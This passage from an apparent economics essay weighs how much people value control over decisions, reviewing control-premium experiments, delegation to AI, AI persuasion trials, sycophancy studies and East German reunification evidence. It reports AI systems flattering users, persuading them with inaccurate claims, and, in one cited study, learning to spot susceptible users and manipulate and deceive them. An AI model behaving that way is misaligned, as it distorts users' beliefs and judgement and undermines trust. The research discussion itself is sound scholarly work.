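The same people then priced each gamble as a plain lottery, with no project to run and nobody in charge. Someone who cared only about the money would price the lottery that matched keeping control the same as the one that matched handing it over. On average, though, people valued the second about 17% more. The principals had required a better gamble before they would give up control, and the difference measures how much they valued the right to decide in itself. Attitudes to risk can't explain the difference, since they affect both prices.

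The principal's decision also affected what the agent earned, so part of the 17% may reflect a taste for power over someone else. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, avoided this by letting people bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. To maximize their expected earnings, given their beliefs about their chances, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

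An earlier working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the method in detail, with slightly different figures for participants' choices. The experiment had 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main version, they looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated how likely they or their partner would be to get it right. They learned only afterwards that they would choose between \$20 if they answered one question correctly and \$20 if their partner answered another correctly. Someone who picks a 45% chance of winning the \$20 through her own answer over a 51% chance through her partner's gives up \$1.20 on average. The typical sacrifice was \$1.19 by one estimate and \$0.62 by a stricter one.

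Overconfidence explained about two thirds of the participants' tendency to bet on themselves, so it was important to ask for their beliefs first. Participants also varied a lot. Of the 69 whose choices fitted a consistent rule, 18 would pay for control by the stricter method, 6 would pay to avoid it and 45 would do neither. Many of those 45 still bet on themselves when the odds were equal.

People might also prefer to bet on themselves because they know less about a stranger. To check this, Owens and colleagues gave some participants much more information about their partner. Individuals' average premium didn't fall, but the premium almost vanished when all the group's choices were pooled. A few participants who repeatedly gave up control seem to account for the discrepancy, but the group had only 26 people, so it's hard to be sure.

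These two experiments support the welfarist by showing that control can have a price apart from its results, and that economists can measure this price without adding a value of their own. But the size of the price doesn't carry over to larger questions. If people would pay 15% of their consumption to avoid losing nine tenths of their control, $b$ would be about 0.07, and the fivefold handover would be as good as a 4.25-fold rise in consumption with full control. The 15% was a share of about \$8, though, and the control at stake was over one quiz answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would pay 15% of their income, or far more or less, to keep control of a government.

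### Handing decisions to AI

In two experiments, people were more willing to delegate decisions to a machine than to a person. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) offered the same participants a human agent and an AI agent. Participants preferred the AI but used both agents too little, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) found the same preference for algorithms among lenders in a trust game.

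This counts slightly against critics who think that losing control to machines is worse than losing it to other people. Perhaps using software feels less like taking orders. The lending game also shows why the decision-maker's preference may be incomplete evidence of the value of control. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, particularly to an algorithm, because they thought the lender had made less effort. Delegating can therefore damage a relationship in ways the person delegating may not foresee.

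In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that negotiated for them, although the negotiating AI produced the largest gains. The paper calls this a control premium. But participants were deliberately not told how good the AI was. Anyone who expected it to negotiate badly had a practical reason to keep the decision, so the true premium could be much smaller, or even zero. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's result is better evidence because their participants knew about the agents' performance.

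Whether people can take a decision back also affects how readily they delegate it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants who set prices for competing firms relied on a pricing algorithm more when they could override it than when they had to commit at the start of each series of rounds. So people who readily let AI do a job don't necessarily put a low value on control, because they may think the ability to override is the part that matters and that they are keeping it. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to a handover with no override.

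*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers a wider range of decisions. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each considered nine everyday tasks from a list of 45. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. For mental health and emotional support, 32% wanted no AI involvement. One participant was happy for an AI to find appointment times but wanted to approve each one before it was confirmed. The paper emphasises this wish to keep the final say, though only 8.8% of the written answers it analysed explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. People who took such a right for granted may not have mentioned it.

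The median participant would pay \$10 once, or \$5 a month, for an automated version of a task. Those figures combine the value of the time saved with any dislike of handing the task over. They also can't reflect a strong wish to keep control, because someone who would pay \$50 to stop an AI taking over a task can only answer zero, and the analysis excluded negative amounts. About 29% of the one-time answers were zero. Some of those people presumably had no use for the service, while others may have hated the idea.

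### Freedom compared with other good things

Surveys can ask about things that laboratory experiments can't put at stake, such as a country's government. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compiled 136 aspects of a good life or a good society, from health and happiness to low inflation. In December 2011 they presented Americans with hypothetical choices between two options that differed on a few of these aspects for the next four years. For example, one option might offer somewhat better health and the other slightly more freedom. The main analysis used answers from 4,608 people. The researchers varied the combinations at random, which let them estimate how much each aspect affected the choices.

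In personal choices, having many options in life and the freedom to choose among them ranked ninth out of 108 aspects. When people imagined voting on a national policy, the same freedom for everyone ranked first of the 108. Only one aspect of society as a whole, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, scored higher. Freedom of speech and political participation also ranked near the top, and GDP was far down the list.

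This is good evidence against assuming that $b$ is zero. But the freedom that scored so highly is mostly freedom over one's own life, and people in the disputed case have plenty of that. Political participation is closer to what they lose, but the survey combined it with freedom of speech, which they might keep.

Respondents' answers may also reflect the people they would like to be. Power over other people ranked last among the personal aspects, and high social status ranked barely higher, although much other research suggests that people care about status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some answers reflect meta-preferences, meaning the preferences people would like to have, and note that these may be a better guide to welfare than everyday behaviour. Welfarists could agree if they count idealised preferences, but not if they want to know what people would actually pay.

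The rankings also differed by age. Respondents over 45 ranked the freedom to choose fifth in personal choices, and younger ones ranked it 35th. A single survey is not enough to tell whether people come to value freedom as they get older or whether later generations care about it less.

The survey doesn't give a price for freedom, because the researchers left out sums of money to keep the questions simple. Even if they had included them, the weights would apply only to small changes from people's current lives, so a calculation using them could show a gain from the fivefold handover even for people it would leave worse off. If people value each good less the more of it they have, a calculated loss is reliable but a calculated gain is not.

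Benjamin and colleagues also propose a test for double counting. Suppose people value a small rise in life satisfaction as much as 3 units of health, and a small rise in freedom as much as 2. If they value both rises together as much as 5 units, the two don't overlap. If they value them as much as only 4, part of the value of freedom is already included in their answers about life satisfaction, and an index that added the two in full would count that part twice. Economists could use this test before adding a measure of agency to an existing well-being index. It wouldn't settle whether control has value beyond people's preferences, because it uses only preferences.

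Alicia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix (2023) compared the value of collective control with money by asking people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies. They found that incomes would have to at least triple before people would give up democratic elections, which is far more than any quiz premium. However, people who imagine a country without elections probably imagine corruption, censorship and police violence too, so their answers may mostly reflect how badly they expect dictators to govern. The laboratory experiments remove that kind of expectation, but their stakes are tiny.

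### Asking people to price a right

A survey could instead describe the disputed case and ask what people would pay to prevent it, a method economists call contingent valuation. It became famous after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, when researchers working for the state asked Americans what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. The median household offered about \$31, which came to \$2.8 billion nationally. Most of those households would never see the Alaskan coast. A survey about human control would be similar, since most people who want humans to stay in charge will never hold office.

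Critics doubted that such answers measured preferences at all. William Desvousges and colleagues, for example, asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were \$80, \$78 and \$88. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that people who give such answers are buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the number of birds.

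The same thing could easily happen with control. If people would pay £60 a year to keep one ministry under human direction and £60 to keep all twenty, pricing the ministries one at a time would give a total of £1,200, while pricing them together would give £60. An analyst couldn't tell which figure to use for $b$. Richard Carson, who led the Alaska study, maintained that well-designed surveys usually find that people will pay more for a larger benefit. In 1993 a panel chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be a starting point for assessing damages in court. It recommended asking how people would vote on a measure with a stated cost, and checking whether the answers varied with the size of the benefit. It also preferred willingness to pay as the more cautious measure, but that measure may greatly understate the loss of a right people already hold.

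Some survey respondents refuse to put a price on a right. They write zero because they think nobody should have to pay for it, or demand an impossible sum because they think it isn't for sale. Analysts often drop these "protest" answers. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 would pay £100 to keep human government, 20 don't care, and 20 protest. The average is £75 if the analyst drops the protesters, £60 if they count as zero, and £260 if each counts as £1,000. In a survey about a bird sanctuary this may be a nuisance, but in one about self-government the protesters may be the people whose view the critics want to defend.

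Mark Sagoff thinks economists misunderstand such views when they convert them into money. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Hardly any expected to hike there and many would have enjoyed the resort, yet nearly all opposed building it. Sagoff concluded that people want some things as consumers and judge others as citizens, and that the judgements they make as citizens should be debated instead of priced. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that decision-makers may give no weight to a value left out of the calculation.

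Including what people would pay for others to have control can cause a different mistake, double counting, as the economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1993. Suppose Anna would pay £100 for a say in how her town is run, and Ben would pay £50 for her to have it because he wants her to be better off. The reform would cost Anna £120 in tax. Their offers add up to £150, so the analyst approves the reform. But it leaves Anna £20 worse off, which isn't what Ben wanted either. By adding Ben's £50, the analyst counted Anna's benefit twice but her cost only once. If Ben instead thinks Anna ought to have a say whether or not it benefits her, adding his £50 doesn't double-count her benefit, but the £50 then expresses a moral judgement. The analyst can't tell from the figure alone which of these Ben meant.

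American regulators have sometimes avoided pricing such values directly. A 2011 executive order allows agencies to consider human dignity and fairness even when they can't put numbers on them. A year earlier, the Department of Justice had found that the costs of making some public toilets easier to use in a wheelchair exceeded the measurable benefits. It calculated that the rule would still be worthwhile if users valued the added safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at about five cents a visit. The department didn't need an exact value, because almost anyone would agree that these benefits were worth more than that.

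The same method works less well for the fivefold handover, where people break even if they would give up 80% of their new consumption to get full control back. Unlike with five cents a visit, it isn't obvious that nearly everyone would give up more than that, or that nearly everyone would give up less.

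## Experiments and usage records on AI changing what people want

A survey of what people would pay for control records only the preferences they have when they answer. If AI systems can change those preferences, the answers may reflect the systems' influence more than the value of control. Researchers have run many experiments on AI influence since 2023, but most did not measure changes in preferences.

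### Changing a belief and changing a preference

A woman who gives control the weight $b=1$ from the running example would need a tenfold rise in consumption to accept a fall in control to 0.1. She expects only a fivefold rise, so she opposes AI government. One chatbot could change her mind by convincing her that the rise would be twentyfold. Another could leave her forecast unchanged but get her to care half as much about control, so that $b=0.5$ and a 3.2-fold rise is enough. In both cases she would tell a pollster that she now supports AI government.

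A welfarist should treat the two cases very differently, because the first chatbot changed a belief and the second changed what she wants. If the belief is false, a welfarist who counts informed preferences can still say that the handover would be as bad for her as halving her consumption. In the second case, correcting her facts wouldn't restore the old weight.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, similarly distinguish mental states that represent what the world is like from those that represent what it ought to be like. They also point out that preferences often follow behaviour, so a system designed only to change what people do may also change what they want. Her vote alone can't show whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. An experimenter has to measure her forecast separately, as Owens and colleagues did when they asked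 people to estimate their chances of winning before offering them bets.

Most experiments on AI measure attitudes, meaning how favourably someone rates a policy or a person. An attitude usually mixes beliefs with preferences. Some experiments measure choices, such as signing a petition, which also depend on effort and on who is asking. To show a lasting change in preference, an experiment would have to find that people make different trade-offs after the influence has stopped, even when they know the facts.

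### Trials of political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group did. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

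The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. This suggests that much of the effect came from changing what people believed, though not always towards the truth. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive.

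Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans in 2024 and assigned each one a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that after about six minutes, Harris voters moved nearly four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved 2.3 points towards Harris. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opponents moved about 10 points. The chatbots seldom changed how the Americans planned to vote.

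AI is now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, some of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had paid time to prepare. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and writing speed and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching.

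When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect of talking to an AI system about policy had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The table lists these results alongside those of the earlier trials. The American figure comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai.

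| Who did the persuading | What the trial measured | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, UK policy issues | Agreement | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbots, 2024 US election | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| AI systems, UK policy issues | Agreement | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, same issues | Agreement | 5–10 months | 5% |
| AI system, charity appeal | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

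A lasting shift of two points is small, but it comes from a single conversation, and many people talk to AI systems every day. If every conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, seven conversations would move someone about 13 points permanently. None of these trials tested whether the effects add up, and the seventh conversation might well add nothing. Even a lasting change in attitude could rest on facts, or supposed facts, that the person still remembers.

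### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied choices as well as attitudes. AI systems talked with 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and democratic reform. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

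The correlation between an approach's effect on attitudes and its effect on signatures was close to zero, and the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

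This is a problem for economists who infer preferences from choices. Someone who saw only the signatures might conclude that people had come to care more about disarmament, when many had acted on a view they already held. The result also matters to the dispute about control, because an AI system could get people to sign away their influence without changing how much they value it, but it could also get them to use influence they would otherwise have left unused. But signing takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation, so larger decisions may be harder to shift.

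### Influence that people don't notice

Lin's participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them about an election, but a writing assistant can influence people without arguing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about a public issue while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. A survey after the task found that participants' own attitudes had moved towards that side. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale.

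According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased suggestions changed opinions more than prewritten arguments did, and warning people about the bias made no difference. This is probably because people who accept a suggestion are, in effect, writing the opinion themselves. One of the issues was whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That question concerns who should share in collective control, but people's answers to it don't show how much they value their own share.

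*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (AIhub, 2023) described an earlier version of this research. At the time, the team was still trying to find out how long such effects last, which a survey taken after the task can't show.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) shows more clearly how the influence works, using interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the assistant's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then elaborated on those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and unlike the office worker turning a disconnected thermostat dial, they really could have changed the result. But without noticing, they had lost some control over which ideas they started from.

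### Assistants that agree with their users

Many AI systems are sycophantic, meaning they agree with users or flatter them when an honest answer would be more useful. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% higher than the others on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured judgements and intentions at the end of one conversation, and people may have behaved differently once they saw the other person.

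Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closer to measuring a change in what people want. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Participants given an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks. Most people still preferred to take a problem to friends and family rather than to an AI, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. The sycophantic AI group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

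Stigler and Becker, who explained changes in behaviour without changes in taste, would probably say this is not a new preference. On their view, people have always liked feeling understood, and these participants had found an easier way to get it. The results fit that reading fairly well, because feeling understood by the AI accounted statistically for over half of the shift. But people who get used to effortless agreement may come to find ordinary friendship disappointing, which looks more like a change in taste. Three weeks is too short to tell these explanations apart, and a sceptic would also want to know what happened after people lost access to the AI.

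There is some evidence that flattery pleases people without changing their minds. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with an AI that was accurate and independent, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or unmodified. Participants found the independent AI less respectful and less satisfying, although it was much better at sticking to correct answers under pressure. But they changed their opinions at similar rates with all four versions. With around 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

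Naveed and Fain also mention an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. So people may ask for an honest assistant and then enjoy a flattering one more. They may not know they are making this choice, since *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users seldom notice sycophancy.

### What people do with assistants in practice

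Experiments show what AI systems can do to people who have agreed to take part. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Neither taking advice nor losing a skill counts as disempowerment in itself. Suppose someone wants to protect a forest and asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If she submits a comment that misstates her position, her action doesn't fit her values, even though she knows the facts and hasn't changed her mind.

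A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

- distorting the person's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion
- taking over the person's value judgements, for example by ruling on whether a partner is a good person
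- taking over actions that express the person's values, for example by scripting messages to a partner word for word.

In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

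The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not seem to fit their values. Some had sent a message the AI drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

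The records do not confirm that users' values were distorted, which would have come closest to the change that critics of the welfarist reply fear. They show people asking an assistant for moral verdicts and apparently accepting them, but not whether those people's values were different a month later. They also concern people's private lives. A user who lets an AI script a break-up has handed over one of her own choices, but her share in collective decisions does not change.

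### When people approve of what weakens their judgement

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment.

A welfarist can reasonably say that some people want to be told what to do. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a real and lasting wish to defer. If so, these users care little about controlling certain personal choices, and respecting their preferences means letting them defer.

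The ratings for confirmed harm suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. So approval depended on whether users could see what had gone wrong. A user who rates a conversation highly because she now falsely believes her colleagues are spying on her isn't expressing an informed preference for being deceived.

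These ratings weaken a common way of applying welfarism, which is to infer people's preferences from what they choose, how they rate it and whether they come back. Sycophantic assistants tended to do well on these measures, even though in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues they left people surer of being right and less willing to repair a conflict. The ratings don't refute welfarism itself, because a welfarist who relies on informed preferences can still count this harm. To do so, however, the welfarist needs evidence about what people would think if they understood what the assistant had done.

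Ratings can also shape the next assistant, because developers use human feedback in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Carroll and colleagues had formally described this incentive to manipulate users. Simulated users may, however, be easier to manipulate than real ones.

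The evidence from a real training system is milder. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies on how helpful, honest and harmless they were, and used it to choose among 32 possible replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering ones. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

### Advertisers and schools do it too

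Welfarists can reply that none of this is unique to AI. Companies advertise, parties canvass and schools teach children what to admire, yet economists still use people's preferences. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American that the influence on American voters was "not a huge effect", though it was substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. If a human canvasser can move someone seven points without making her opinions worthless as evidence, it is hard to see why an AI system that moves her 13 points would make them worthless.

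This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that influence by a machine is corrupting in itself. It works best where influences compete, as when voters hear from both parties or children have parents as well as teachers. It works less well if millions of people write with the same assistant and it leans the same way for all of them, because then the errors don't cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their comparison with human persuaders that even if every campaign could use the best AI systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems will argue for. In the disputed case, AI systems also run the schools and supply much of the news, so there may be little left to compete with them.

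Another answer is that AI can inform people, and it clearly can. Across the 2025 trials, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, and a voter who learns something true about housing policy has better-informed preferences than before. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, under instructions not to fabricate evidence. A welfarist who counts informed preferences should welcome that kind of influence even if it makes people less keen on self-government, since they may have overestimated how well parliaments work.

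In a 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were very bad at telling when an AI system was misinforming them. There was almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated as true ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. Persuasive AI therefore gives people better-informed preferences only if those who build and deploy it make sure it is accurate.

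### Manipulation as an externality or an information failure

To analyze transactions that do hidden damage, economists already distinguish information failures, in which a buyer doesn't know what she is getting, from externalities, in which part of the harm falls on someone outside the deal. A welfarist can treat manipulation as a mixture of the two, much as Perrier does in setting out conditions for efficient markets.

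Suppose an assistant saves each user £25 a month, but its flattery leads her into mistakes that cost her £40. She would stop using it if she knew, so this is an information failure, and telling her might be enough. Suppose instead that the assistant does her no harm but sways her vote in a way that costs other people £40 in total. She might keep using it even if she knew, because she gets the £25 saving while others bear the loss. This is an externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge the company £40 per user. Neither remedy requires giving agency a separate value in the welfare calculation.

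The experiments suggest that warning people about an AI's bias works better when the AI argues with them than when it helps them write. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, which had 2,144 participants, telling people that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less persuasive. Warnings failed with the biased writing assistant. People can discount an argument when they distrust its source, but it is harder to discount a sentence they think of as their own. Rules for developers seem more promising than warnings to users for limiting that kind of influence.

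Setting the charge is harder when an assistant has changed how much people care about control, but randomised experiments can partly solve this problem. Suppose people who have never used an assistant would give up 90% of their consumption to regain full control, while people randomly assigned to use one for a year would give up only 80%. In the running example, that means the assistant lowered $b$ from 1 to 0.7. A regulator could then base the charge on how much control matters to the first group.

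This would require people whom AI hasn't influenced, and they will be hard to find if nearly everybody uses it. The regulator would also have to decide whether the drop from 90% to 80% was damage. If users had simply learned that AI governs better than they had feared, charging the company would penalize it for educating them. Franklin and colleagues would look to people's own wishes about how their preferences change, much as Kanwal and Tran do. But someone has to enforce those wishes, and in the disputed case the regulators are AI systems too.

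### The experiment still to do

These studies measured agreement with policies, support for candidates, signatures, donations, confidence in being right and whom people turn to for advice. None asked participants what they would give up to keep a decision in their own hands, so $b$ could have fallen or risen in any of them without the researchers noticing.

Existing methods could measure whether using AI changes how much people value deciding for themselves. Researchers could randomly assign people to use an assistant for several months and offer them, before and after, the bets that Owens and colleagues used, with an AI system in place of the human partner. Participants would know how often they and the AI system were right. If they gave up 10% of their expected winnings to stay in control at the start and only 4% at the end, with the odds unchanged, the assistant would have made them value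 deciding for themselves less. The researchers would then take the assistant away and offer the bets again six months later, to see whether participants would again give up 10%.

Even a clear result would apply only to small personal decisions. To learn about collective control, researchers would have to give groups a real say over something that matters to them, such as a shared budget, and measure how much they would pay to keep that say rather than hand it to an AI system that would manage the budget equally well.

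## Observational evidence on whether people adapt to losing control

Nobody has run an experiment of that kind, but citizens of some countries have lost control of their governments, and in some cases regained it. *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2024) describes how support for democracy rose in Argentina and Chile after they became democracies, and fell in Venezuela as its democracy collapsed.

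The Venezuelan case looks like the adaptation that critics of the welfarist reply expect, in which people care less about control once they have lost it. But Venezuelans may instead have decided that their democracy had worked badly, or become afraid to tell an interviewer that they wanted it back.

### Contentment, indifference and fear

Much of the evidence on adaptation comes from surveys that ask how satisfied people are with their lives. To see why these can't reveal the weight $b$ that people give control, suppose that someone's reported satisfaction depends on how her situation compares with what she is used to:

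$$S=\ln c+b\ln a-m,$$

where $m$ gradually catches up with the current value of $\ln c+b\ln a$. In the fivefold handover with $b=1$, her satisfaction starts at 0, drops to −0.69 and then climbs back to 0 as she gets used to things. She would still give up 90% of her consumption to regain full control. If $b$ also fell to 0.1, her satisfaction would end up at 0 as well, but she would give up only 21%. An economist who looked only at her recovery couldn't tell these cases apart.

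In "Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis", Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people to rate their moods at random moments during a week, and found little difference between the groups. Yet when other researchers have asked dialysis patients how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy, many have offered a substantial share, so they still wanted working kidneys even though they had got used to dialysis.

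Fear is a separate problem, because people may misstate what they want under social or political pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". Researchers can detect it with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I support the government", then ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60% of people support the government, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer.

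In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used list experiments in "Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States". On four measures, support was about 25 percentage points higher when they asked directly. Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017), in "Is Putin's Popularity Real?", found a gap of less than 10 points in Russia. Because the gap varies, economists can't correct for fear by subtracting a standard amount from every dictator's ratings. List experiments are imprecise, and they measure how many people hold a view but not what they would give up for it.

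The table lists what one would expect to see in each case if the woman in the example had no power over her government.

| What has happened | Reported satisfaction | What she tells an interviewer | What she would give up, in private, for full control | What happens once she can speak freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has got used to it but still wants control | Recovers | She wants control back | 90% | Her answer stays the same |
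| She now cares less about control | Recovers | She doesn't much mind | 21% | Her answer changes slowly, if at all |
| She is afraid | She may say it has recovered | She doesn't much mind | 90% | Her answer changes at once |

The last column suggests that interviewing people after the regime has gone is a way to tell fear from a real change in preferences.

### East Germans after reunification

Germany offers an unusually good opportunity to do this. The Allies divided the country after the war for reasons unrelated to its inhabitants' views of the state. East Germans lived under communism until 1990, when they abruptly joined the West German system.

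Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large household survey that asked people in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for families, the old, the sick, the unemployed and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that this was wholly or mostly the state's job. The East German secret police no longer existed, so fear can't explain the answer.

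The gap between East and West was larger among people who had lived longer under communism. It was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975, who had known communism only as children or young teenagers, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. About a quarter of the average gap seems to reflect self-interest, since the East was poorer and received large transfers from the West.

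The gap between East and West Germans narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that at this pace it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification, and that about two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds rather than from older people dying. This was too optimistic. There was still a gap when the survey repeated the questions in 2017, and on average individual East Germans had stopped moving towards Western views after 2002. Even people born after reunification were more likely to favour the state if their parents came from the East.

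Some of the original difference may have existed before communism. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) finds that the areas that became East and West Germany already differed on many social and economic measures before the war. It also notes that a fifth of the East's population fled before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and that those who left weren't a random sample. If people who disliked an active state were more likely to leave, those who stayed would favour it more even if communism had changed nobody's mind. This can't fully explain the difference, because many of those who stayed changed their views after 1990, but it makes the size of communism's effect uncertain.

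The study gives good evidence that a political system can change what people want from government, and that the change can outlast the system by decades. But it doesn't measure $b$, because someone can want the state to pay her pension and also want a vote on who runs it. The answers also partly reflect beliefs, since East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine how people's lives turn out.

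East Germans' behaviour in 1989 and 1990 suggests that many still cared about political control. After four decades without a free election, they held mass protests to demand one, and 93% of those eligible voted when it came. Kuran argues that many had hidden their opposition until they saw how many others shared it. But East Germans could also watch West German television, and many were voting for West German living standards as much as for a say in government.

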